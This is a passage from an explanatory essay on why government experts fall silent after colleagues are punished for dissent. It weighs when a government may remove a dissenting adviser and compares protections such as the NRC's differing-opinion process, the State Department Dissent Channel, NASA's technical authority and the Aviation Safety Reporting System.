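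Thomson is a useful witness because he watched the policy being made, but he was also a critic of the war explaining how it had gone wrong. He named causes of the silence other than punishment. Some senior officials blocked pessimistic cables that officers had been willing to write. Other officials kept quiet in meetings to preserve their influence for a later fight, much like the honest adviser in Morris's model. President Johnson heard strong objections from George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and escalated the war anyway, so franker cables might have made little difference to him.

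This case is more relevant than the Soviet one to advisers in a democracy, because the penalty was a lost career. But many of the diplomats' judgments were political, such as how long a government could keep its people's loyalty, and these are harder to demonstrate to a colleague than an engineer's test data. Thomson's claim about fear would be more convincing if historians compared officers' private letters with their cables and found that the two differed most among officers who had known the dismissed men.

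### Other reasons for silence

Junior employees may keep quiet simply because they are junior. Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", and Milliken and colleagues cite evidence that it is stronger when the news has to go to a superior. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. Punishment could still be a cause, since watching a respected colleague lose a job could make others feel powerless.

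Loyalty can keep people silent even without a threat. Eight of the 40 people interviewed worried that speaking up would hurt someone else, and one woman didn't want a boss she liked to feel that she was "snitching on him".

Each of these explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause of silence | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear after a penalty | Reports soften soon afterwards, mostly among people who know about it and could suffer the same |
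| Hierarchy | Junior staff hold back both before and after the penalty |
| Group loyalty | People criticise other teams' work more freely than their own team's |
| Deadlines | Warnings become rarer as the date approaches and recover once it has passed |
| Shared error | Private notes are as optimistic as the official advice |
| Political climate | Caution rises at about the same time in agencies that punished nobody |

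The historical cases and the surveys of federal scientists do little to separate the effect of punishment from other possible causes of silence. Thiokol's engineers faced a deadline, a hierarchy and a powerful customer at the same time, and Vaughan's account of Challenger adds years of shared error as another possible cause. The Oppenheimer hearing took place during a much wider hunt for Communists.

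Silence caused by fear can also look like a shared mistake. Suppose three engineers on a team of ten doubt that a dam is safe, but stop saying so after a colleague's dismissal. The other seven no longer hear objections and may sincerely become more confident. Their private notes would then match their official reports, and a researcher who read only those seven engineers' notes would conclude that nobody was hiding anything.

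### When punishment provokes dissent

Punishing one prominent expert has sometimes produced more open dissent. Examples include the Los Alamos petition after the Oppenheimer hearing, the protests that helped Astin return to the Bureau of Standards, and the resignations after Nutt's dismissal.

However, most of the protesters were objecting to how the government had treated a colleague, not giving it new technical advice. A physicist could sign a petition for Oppenheimer and still leave a doubt about a weapon out of a report. Archives would keep the petition but not the omitted doubt, so the record probably makes backlash look more common relative to silence than it was.

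Open protest is also easier when people can act together or have other careers to fall back on. An information systems worker whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had neither advantage. He raised a concern, was told to shut up, and decided he couldn't risk his job by pursuing it. He said the experience was making him a "yes man". People can be cautious even when they protest, as with NASA's Voyager letter, which more than half of the signers signed anonymously.

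Severity may matter too, since a mild penalty could mostly anger colleagues while a harsh one could mostly frighten them. The Soviet terror and the protests over Astin fit this idea, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to test it.

### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would need a record of what experts believed before they reported it. For example, an agency could have 40 regional offices that inspect dams. Before filing an official report, each engineer would give an independent archive a sealed estimate of the chance that the dam will fail. The agency couldn't open these estimates, but researchers could compare them with the official ones.

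Suppose that the official estimates are initially 1 percentage point lower than the sealed ones everywhere, perhaps because engineers never like giving directors bad news. The agency then dismisses an engineer over a warning. In offices where staff hear about it, the gap grows to 4 points. In offices where they don't, it grows to 2 points, because a new minister has made everyone more cautious. The effect of the dismissal is the difference between the two increases:

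(4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 percentage points

The first subtraction removes ordinary deference to superiors, and the second removes the change in political climate. Researchers would also have to follow engineers who left and collect sealed estimates from their replacements, or they would miss a selection effect. They would need copies of the advice the director received to learn whether it got worse. Later inspections would show whether the sealed estimates were accurate, which would help detect errors the engineers shared.

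The hardest part would be finding offices where nobody had heard about the dismissal, because news that frightened people in one office would probably reach the other 39 within a day. Researchers could instead compare engineers who have strong job protection with engineers in at-will posts. Both groups would hear the news, but only the at-will engineers could easily lose their jobs over a warning. Researchers would have to check that the two groups had behaved similarly before the dismissal. Frightened engineers might also distrust the archive and soften their sealed estimates, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

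Researchers could not ethically ask an agency to dismiss someone for a study, but they could test smaller penalties in a laboratory. Volunteers would receive private readings about a simulated dam and advise a director who controlled their bonus. Half of them, chosen at random, would first watch the director take away another adviser's bonus for an accurate warning. The rest would watch an adviser lose the same bonus in a random draw. If the first group then reported fewer of their own bad readings, the punishment would be the cause. Losing a bonus is much less serious than losing a career, so researchers would still need the sealed estimates to measure the size of the effect in a real agency.

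## When may a government rightly remove an expert who disagrees?

A government does not have to keep every expert who disagrees with it, even if punishing one expert makes others less honest. Some are wrong, some do their jobs badly, and some keep fighting a decision long after losing the argument. But it is hard to allow removals for good reasons without giving officials an excuse to retaliate.

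### The case for removal

One argument for letting elected leaders remove experts freely is that voters can dismiss a president but not a toxicologist, so the president must answer for what the government does, including what it does on bad advice. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which struck down limits on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It seems unfair to blame leaders for the work of people they could not choose or dismiss.

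Leaders also need advisers they trust. A minister who expects his private conversations to appear in the newspapers will stop having them, and an adviser he no longer believes can't usefully warn him. Roberts wrote that Congress and the courts may not "saddle" a president "with those with whom he cannot work".

Technical advice is also rarely free of value judgments. A toxicologist can estimate how many workers a solvent will harm, but whether that harm justifies closing a factory depends on how people weigh health against jobs. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts but wrote separately, observed that policymaking by experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". An adviser who says that science requires the stricter limit is claiming more authority than her evidence gives her, and a minister may fairly object.

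Job protection also covers officials who were not chosen for their expertise. Gorsuch gives the example of William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the Federal Trade Commission in 1925. He seems to have owed the post mainly to party loyalty, and he had close ties to lumber companies that had received bad publicity from a commission investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful. If one government fills expert posts with loyalists, strict protection forces the next government to keep them.

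Together, these points support removing incompetent advisers. They also suggest that a leader may dismiss a competent adviser who campaigns against a settled policy, because the adviser is using the standing of a public post to fight a decision that is someone else's to make.

### The case against

Accountability requires leaders to control decisions, but it doesn't obviously require them to control what experts report. A leader who can overrule an adviser already controls the decision. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth make a similar point in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (2026) about lower-ranking officials who hold some legal power. Their superiors can override them, and the president can remove the superiors. A toxicologist who only writes memos has even less power. Her director can read her memo, keep a weaker limit than she recommends and answer for that choice.

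Democratic accountability may require a government to keep an expert who disagrees. Voters can't fairly judge a minister who left a dangerous dam full unless they can find out what his engineers told him. If he dismisses the engineer who wrote a warning and her colleagues stop writing them, he can truthfully say after the next collapse that nobody warned him.

A leader who can remove people for their findings can't rely on those findings. In the example of the 1,000 dams, even an honest reassurance loses its value once the engineer could be fired for giving a warning.

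Congress acted on a similar concern about Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, which needs foreign listeners' trust. To protect its journalistic integrity, Congress gave a separate board the final say over hiring and firing its director. The leaders of its parent agency tried to dismiss the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, upheld an order blocking the dismissal, more than four months after the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. Although a news director and a technical adviser do different work, both are useful only if their audience believes they would report bad news.

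These replies are weaker against the point about trust. Nobody can force a minister to listen, and an adviser he ignores protects no one, so there is good reason to let leaders choose the close advisers who help them decide. But the need for trust is a poor reason to let them choose who measures the seepage in a dam, because other people rely on that measurement and it should be the same whoever is minister.

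### Content and conduct

One possible compromise is to protect an adviser's conclusions but not all of their conduct. The test is whether the adviser would have been punished for the same act if the finding had been the opposite. Suppose a toxicologist gives an unauthorised interview saying that the solvent limit is too lax, and the director dismisses her. If he would have welcomed an unauthorised interview praising the limit, he is punishing her for her conclusion.

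| What the toxicologist does | Content or conduct | May the agency remove her? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the director that the limit is too lax | Content | No |
| Makes serious errors again and again | Quality of work | Yes, if it would remove someone whose errors favoured the policy |
| Gives a reporter a company's trade secrets | Conduct | Yes |
| Uses her official title in a campaign against the limit | Conduct | Usually, if she ignores a warning |
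| Repeats a published finding in a lecture | Both | Not for the finding alone |

Removal is harder to judge when an adviser has repeated a finding in public. If the government may punish that, it can tolerate honest advice in private while hiding it from everyone else. Even a rule forbidding all advisers to speak publicly, whatever their views, would mainly hide unfavourable findings, because ministers can announce the favourable ones themselves. But if advisers could never be punished for public statements, one could attend a confidential meeting and then campaign against its outcome, and the minister would soon stop inviting her.

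One test is what the expert's public statement adds to the finding. A government can't fairly punish an adviser who repeats a published estimate, makes clear that she speaks for herself and corrects an official who misquotes it, even if she embarrasses the government. If she adds that ministers should repeal the law, she is making a political claim that her expertise can't settle. David Nutt did some of each. He reported a finding when he ranked cannabis as less harmful than alcohol, and he attacked ministers' conduct when he accused them of distorting the evidence.

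Officials can also describe an expert's opinions as misconduct. Two of Oppenheimer's judges said they were not punishing his opinions, then faulted him for a lack of enthusiasm, and the EPA accused a signer of its dissent letter of "conduct unbecoming". Officials can similarly abuse the charge that an adviser has gone beyond the evidence, because they usually need experts to tell them how far the evidence goes. The charge is more believable when other scientists in the field agree with it, including some who dislike the policy.

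### The First Amendment and duty speech

American constitutional law nearly reverses this test. It gives some protection to what government employees say in public as citizens, but none to the advice they write as part of their jobs.

The rule comes from a dispute over a search warrant. In February 2000 a defence lawyer asked Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, to check the sworn statement police used to get the warrant. Ceballos concluded that it contained serious misrepresentations. For example, it described tyre tracks on a road, but he thought parts of the road's surface could hardly have held them. He wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case, but his supervisors went ahead with it. He said they then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. They replied that they had legitimate reasons, such as staffing needs.

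In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect Ceballos's memo. Earlier cases had protected public employees who spoke as citizens on matters of public concern, such as a teacher who wrote to a newspaper about school funding, unless the employer had an adequate reason to restrict them. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Ceballos had not spoken as a citizen, because writing such memos was his job and an employer may control work it has commissioned. He also warned that the opposite rule would have judges overseeing routine communications inside government offices.

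That worry is reasonable, since a supervisor has to be able to tell a scientist that her memo is badly argued. But the ruling covers good memos as well as bad ones. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, asked what should happen when a memo is unwelcome because it reveals facts the supervisor would rather hide. His examples included an engineer who lost his job after telling supervisors that a dam might be structurally unstable.

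Stevens also thought it "perverse" to give employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors. The Constitution does not protect a toxicologist's memo to her director, but it may protect a letter to a newspaper that makes the same points. Kennedy answered that an employer troubled by this can create internal channels for criticism, though an agency that punishes critics has little reason to do so. Justice David Souter, also dissenting, would have let employees claim protection for official speech about wrongdoing or threats to health and safety, which would include many technical warnings.

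### When whistleblower law covers technical dissent

Kennedy also pointed to whistleblower statutes as a source of protection. The main federal one, the Whistleblower Protection Act, covers employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste of money, officials abusing their power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety.

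Technical experts will most often need the protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger. Judges applying this test consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. An engineer who reports that a particular dam will probably fail in the next flood has a strong claim. Her claim is weaker if she reports that the agency's safety margins are too thin in general, even if heeding that warning would save more lives.

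The Act gives less protection to disagreement over policy. It excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the wrongs or dangers the Act lists. Suppose the law lets the director choose the solvent limit, and he sets it at twice what the toxicologist's data support. The Act protects her objection if she reasonably believes the limit will soon poison workers at particular plants, but not merely because she is right about the data.

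In 2012 Congress extended the law to cover disclosures about censorship of research, which it defined as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". This comes closer to protecting content, because it covers what officials do to a finding. But the scientist must also reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of the harms the law already listed. If a director cuts a scientist's result from a report and the only consequence is a somewhat worse policy, the scientist may have no claim.

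### The June 2026 reclassification

Under *Garcetti*, the First Amendment does not protect what government employees say as part of their jobs, and the whistleblower statute no longer protects the roughly 8,000 employees whom President Trump moved to at-will posts in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the statute excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which is how the president has classified these jobs. These employees also lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

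The administration reads that description more broadly than earlier presidents did. Its instructions include jobs that involve "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations, which could cover a toxicologist who comments on a draft rule. But AIP reported that the order reached far fewer people than the 50,000 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) first estimated.

The administration's reasons closely follow the accountability argument. The order, as quoted by Vergano, called the power to remove such staff for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form* reports that White House adviser James Sherk told Trump at the signing that some employees were pushing their own agenda against the voters' wishes. The administration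 promised to make removal decisions "without regard to political affiliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees*.

Misconduct and poor performance are good reasons to dismiss someone, and the government has an interest in shortening the usual process if it takes too long. But the order removes the outside appeal. The agency no longer has to convince anyone else that misconduct took place, so it can dismiss a scientist for an unwelcome finding, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from a dismissal for bad work. The promise about political affiliation doesn't help that scientist, since she may belong to the president's own party.

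The one remaining safeguard is OPM's requirement that agencies adopt internal policies against retaliation and similar abuses. But an agency's own general counsel reviews whistleblower complaints, according to Defense One (2026). In-house lawyers can be a weak check. At the EPA, an agency lawyer warned political appointees about retaliation, but they still punished the signers of the dissent letter.

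### Can the president dismiss civil servants directly?

The June order relies on an exception that Congress wrote. The administration has also claimed that the president can dismiss civil servants regardless of what Congress has written, because Article II of the Constitution gives the president "the executive Power."

The argument about removal depends on the type of official. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, need the president's nomination and the Senate's approval. Inferior officers, such as immigration judges, exercise "significant authority" under a principal officer's supervision. Most other civil servants are employees.

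*Slaughter* concerned principal officers, and the Court said it was not ruling on anyone else. But Roberts also wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", without saying how far down the ranks this applies. The ABA Journal reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, found it notable that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, on the same day because of its "distinct historical tradition". Few scientific bodies could rely on a similar history.

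Trial judges have so far refused to extend the ruling to the civil service. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them. Baker and colleagues report that Judge Michael Nachmanoff relied on that precedent when he ruled for Mary Comans, whom the administration had dismissed as finance chief of the federal disaster agency.

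Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, reached the same conclusion on 26 October. Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years when the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing Article II. She alleged that the real reason was her supposed politics or her father, the former FBI director James Comey, a longtime foe of Trump. The government argued that Congress can't limit the removal of federal prosecutors, because they exercise powers that belong to the president alone. Furman said this contradicted nearly two centuries of precedent. He ruled that the dismissal also broke civil service law, which requires proper cause, notice and a chance to respond, and he awarded her back pay. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

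The reasoning in Comey's case should help scientists, although the case wasn't about technical dissent. A prosecutor can charge people with crimes, and so exercises far more of the president's power than a toxicologist does. If Congress may protect the prosecutor's job, it can presumably protect the toxicologist's too. However, the ruling helps only people whom the civil service law still covers. A scientist in a reclassified post could convince a court that Congress may protect her and still lose, unless the court also found the reclassification unlawful.

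The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that two dismissed immigration judges were inferior officers whom the president could remove at will. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear their case, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. The case is still pending. Appeals courts usually sit in panels of three and reserve the full bench for their most important cases, as Wagner (2026) noted in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*. A trial judge has also let another dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*.

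The board's position has weakened too. Baker and colleagues report that its members now serve at the president's pleasure, that it has stopped calling itself independent, and that the administration has moved the lawyers who draft its decisions to at-will posts. Six of the dismissed EPA employees appealed to this board.

If the courts abandon *Perkins*, much will depend on who counts as an officer. Baker and colleagues expect the test to be whether a statute or regulation gives the person power to decide something, regardless of rank, staff or budget. An expert who only gives technical advice would probably be an employee. A dam inspector with legal power to order a reservoir drained could then be easier for the president to dismiss than a colleague who can only recommend draining it.

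## Which protections for technical dissent have worked?

A court can reinstate a dismissed expert, but usually long after officials have made the decision she objected to. Some agencies have therefore set up formal channels for experts to object while the decision can still be changed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published the most about how its channels work. Dissenters there generally get a hearing and an answer, but there is little evidence of how often they change a decision, and many believed they had suffered for objecting. A confidential reporting system for pilots is used far more than the NRC's channels, and it withholds pilots' names from the officials who could punish them.

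### Two channels at the nuclear regulator

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year about reactors and nuclear materials. An engineer who disagrees with one should first talk to her supervisor, and most disagreements end there. If hers doesn't, she can use one of two formal options, depending on whether the agency has settled its position.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with a draft document can use the non-concurrence process. The agency created it in 2006 to replace procedures that varied by office, according to its blog (NRC, 2014). The employee declines to approve the draft and writes down why. If she asks for a written evaluation, a coordinator summarises her objections and asks her to agree to the summary before anyone answers them, according to the NRC's instructions for the form. This makes it harder for managers to rebut a weaker argument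 than the one she made. The coordinator then records what the agency did about her objections and why, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.

Once the agency has adopted a position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". A directive from NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

1. A programme manager checks that the issue is eligible.
2. A panel of NRC experts who are independent of the disputed issue reviews it and writes a report.
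3. The head of an office or region, or a deputy, makes a decision and gives the dissenter the reasons.
4. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners.

A dissenter who wants to keep their identity confidential can have a manager act on their behalf. Contractors can also file an opinion, but they can't appeal.

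Few people use either channel, as the yearly counts in one NRC *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) show:

| Year | Differing professional opinions | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018, to August | 4 | 4 |

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in 2026 that the two channels together received about ten filings a year or fewer (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026), well below the 14 to 27 a year between 2014 and 2017. Managers may be settling more disputes in conversation, or staff may have become more afraid to file. Interviewees for an internal review broadly agreed that the numbers can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and so don't measure whether the channels work (Harrison, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, 2018).

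### Did the objections change decisions?

In 2018, the NRC's tracking systems didn't hold enough data to show which protections had worked. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two channels and checked them against that data. The data confirmed the complaints about delay but didn't cover the other concerns.

The opinions of people who used these processes are the next best evidence, and they conflict. NRC (2014) surveyed employees who had filed differing professional opinions, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision. But in a 2013 survey of people who had used the non-concurrence process, only 32% of respondents said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

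The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both channels even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. There is a good case for this, since a written objection lets a later official, or Congress, see what the engineers knew. But managers who would be content with a channel that never changed a decision have less reason to notice if their own has no effect on decisions.

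Dissenters can also get an answer too late to affect the decision they objected to. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service, but the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC approved the requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval, according to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017). By 2023 the agency's target for deciding such a case was 135 business days, or more than six months. On that timetable, the 62 days would have ended long before the dissenters got an answer, although they might still have influenced the next similar request.

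### What happened to the people who objected

In the 2013 survey of non-concurrence users, 75% of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed out on promotions, and 25% reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). An NRC spokesman replied that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had filed an objection that January and still had his job. But he was a senior manager, so his experience is weak evidence of the risk to a junior engineer.

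People who had filed differing professional opinions were much happier. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received awards. They may have been happier because a non-concurrence delays a document the engineer's own managers want to issue, whereas a differing opinion goes to a separate panel after the decision. The survey also went only to the 12 filers who still worked at the NRC, which had received 28 opinions since 2004, so it missed anyone who had left because of how the agency treated them.

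The NRC released a study of reprisals against its own dissenters in a *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), but blacked out the results for these small groups. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had obtained an uncensored page. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey about differing professional opinions said they had suffered a negative consequence. He conceded that "everyone" might have been one person, since every result in the survey was either 100% or 0%, but added that more than one dissenter had told him privately that they had given that answer.

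The strongest evidence that objecting could hurt a career comes from a 2010 audit by the NRC's inspector general, described in the reprisal study. The audit confirmed that several employees received lower ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but the auditors could not establish that the filing caused the drop. A manager might have resented the objection, or a long-running dispute might have led to both the objection and the lower rating.

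Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable, with response rates of nearly 80%, according to Lochbaum. In these surveys, the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, and the share who believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Neither share changed significantly between 2009 and 2015. The timing of these gains fits the revision of one channel in 2004 and the creation of the other in 2006, but other changes at the agency could also explain them.

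Many employees still distrusted the channels. In 2015 about a third thought that using them would harm an employee's career, and about half didn't know whether it would. Roughly 15% said they would not use them, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, which is about one employee in eight (0.15 × 0.82 ≈ 12%).

The study found only about five reports of reprisal in the previous three years. Reprisals may have been rare, or, as the study suggested, employees may have feared further retaliation if they reported them. The NRC's anti-harassment policy didn't cover harassment over a technical disagreement, and the inspector general could send a complaint back to the managers it was about. By 2023 the agency had adopted a separate policy on retaliation for raising safety concerns.

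### Faster answers since March 2026

In March 2026 the NRC sharply shortened both processes, prompted by Congress and an executive order from President Trump. It now aims to settle a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from 59 historically, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. Staff rank issues by their importance to safety and spend more effort on the serious ones. Those assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is done. The agency won't review an issue it has already dealt with.

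King told Nuclear News that many past cases were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on them. *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had also recommended matching the response to the safety stakes. Faster answers would have helped the Palo Verde dissenters too.

However, the two sides often disagree about how important the issue is. An engineer may object because she thinks her colleagues have underestimated a hazard. If the person who ranks her objection shares their estimate, it gets a quick review and rejection. The agency tested the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. That shows the agency can answer quickly, but not that it can spot a serious problem most of its staff have missed.

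The change came while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, when staff were likely to have more to object to. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the new rules, along with management's responses. They had to ask because the agency doesn't publish all of them. For example, in a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that an employee had objected to part of the plan, but put the objection and the reply in a non-public attachment.

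### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats disagreed with the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send dissenting messages to the department's policy planning staff, who work directly for the Secretary of State. The staff pass each message to senior officials and prepare a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals against diplomats who use the channel.

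The State Department's Dissent Channel can get a warning to the department's leaders quickly. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats at the U.S. embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse as American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied. Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, which left little time to change the outcome.

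Using the channel can also annoy the people in power. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Like many dissents sent through the channel, this one was more about policy than technical judgement.

In 2025, officers from the State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency, used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID. The diplomats' professional association gave ten of them an award, and its magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2026), credits their message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny of the decision. The administration still closed USAID as a separate agency. The association is not a neutral source, since it honored the officers for the message, and the court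 cases and press coverage at the time could have prompted the same inquiries.

The channel still formally exists, and a State Department (2026) rule dated 2 January exempts dissent messages from the review that employees' other statements may have to go through. But according to a Politico report summarised by AlterNet, there is "a pervasive sense of fear at many posts" about voicing dissent, even over basic policy, and promotions now depend partly on whether an official has shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals. A rule against reprisals offers little protection if a promotion board can count dissent as a lack of fidelity.

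### NASA's separate engineering chain

After the Columbia accident, NASA tried to make its engineers less dependent on the managers whose projects they check. Programme managers remain responsible for cost and schedule. Engineers and safety specialists called technical authorities decide whether a project may depart from a technical requirement. They are funded from outside the programme and report to people outside it, so a manager who dislikes an engineer's answer should be unable to cut that engineer's budget.

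NASA also founded an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run independent tests and analyses. Anyone at the agency can ask it for help. The Challenger and Columbia engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe without the data to do so. Job protection can't solve that problem, but the center can help an engineer in that position get the data.

If the disagreement continues, an engineer can declare a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes up the programme and technical chains together, as far as the administrator if necessary.

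It is hard to say how often this changes a decision. Harrison's comparison of several organisations found that NASA measured its system's performance only through questions in safety surveys. In the 2024 Starliner dispute, the separate reporting chain didn't make managers listen, but it probably helped keep the argument going because the doubters didn't answer to the programme.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

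In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety problems, but they were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System.

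A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip as a receipt and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years. By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

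That figure is not directly comparable with the NRC's handful of dissents, because there are far more pilots than nuclear engineers and the waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Most reports also describe a mistake or a hazard rather than a disagreement with an official decision. Still, after the government moved the reports in 1976 to a body that couldn't penalise the people who sent them, a group with good reason to keep quiet began to report in large numbers.

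### JASON and its sponsors

JASON offers a different kind of protection. This group of scientists, mostly professors, began advising the Defense Department in 1960. Members study technical questions over the summer, often using classified information, and have university jobs to return to. The group has also long chosen its own new members, so an official who dislikes its conclusions can't fill it with friendlier people, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with the vaccine committee.

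The sponsor can still end the contract. In 2002 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit several candidates DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it. Another office in the department took over the funding within months. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the group's contract, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons stepped in with funding so the group could continue.

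Neither case is clearly retaliation for a finding. The 2002 dispute was over who could choose the group's members, and the Pentagon said it based the 2019 decision on what advice it needed and how best to buy it. Both times the group survived because another part of the government wanted its advice. An advisory body with a single sponsor would not have had that option.

### Who answers, who is named and who pays

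| Arrangement | Who receives the dissent | Is a written answer required? | Can officials identify the dissenter? | Who controls jobs and money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Managers handling the draft | If the employee asks | Yes | NRC managers |
| NRC differing opinion | A panel of colleagues, then a senior manager | Yes, with reasons | Usually | NRC managers |
| Dissent Channel | The Secretary of State's policy staff | Yes | Yes | State Department leaders |
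| NASA formal dissent | Senior programme and technical officials | Yes | Usually | NASA leaders, but not the programme |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | No | Not by the FAA | Airlines control jobs and the FAA controls licences |
| JASON | The agency that ordered the study | No | As a group | Universities pay salaries and sponsors pay for studies |

It is hard to answer an expert's objection while keeping the expert anonymous. NASA can collect a pilot's report and return the strip with the pilot's name on it because nobody needs to argue with the pilot. A panel weighing an engineer's objection, however, will want to question her. An intermediary can carry messages between them, but in a small field people may be able to tell who made the argument from its content.

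The NRC effectively conceded this in 2018, when Lochbaum appealed against the censoring of the reprisal study. It replied that so few people had filed dissents, and so many of their names were public, that releasing even percentages could expose what individuals had said. Yet the agency's own staff had been able to read the uncensored study, including the supervisors and colleagues most able to punish those individuals.

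A formal channel for dissent can leave dissenters worse off by identifying them. Tim Whitehouse, who runs the federal employees' group PEER, argues that scientists who file formal dissents risk their careers. In *Scientific Integrity Is Not a Popularity Contest*, he adds that agencies sometimes have colleagues outvote the dissenter to create the appearance of consensus. Such a vote doesn't show that the dissenter is wrong.

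A dissent channel can also quiet objections without changing decisions. An engineer files an objection, a panel considers it, a manager writes a courteous reply, and the original decision stands. That may be the right result, since many objections are mistaken. But if it happens every time, the channel only lets managers show that they listened and encourages the engineer to stop arguing. Publishing the replies makes it harder to brush objections aside, because outsiders can judge whether the replies answer them. Harrison notes that the Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.

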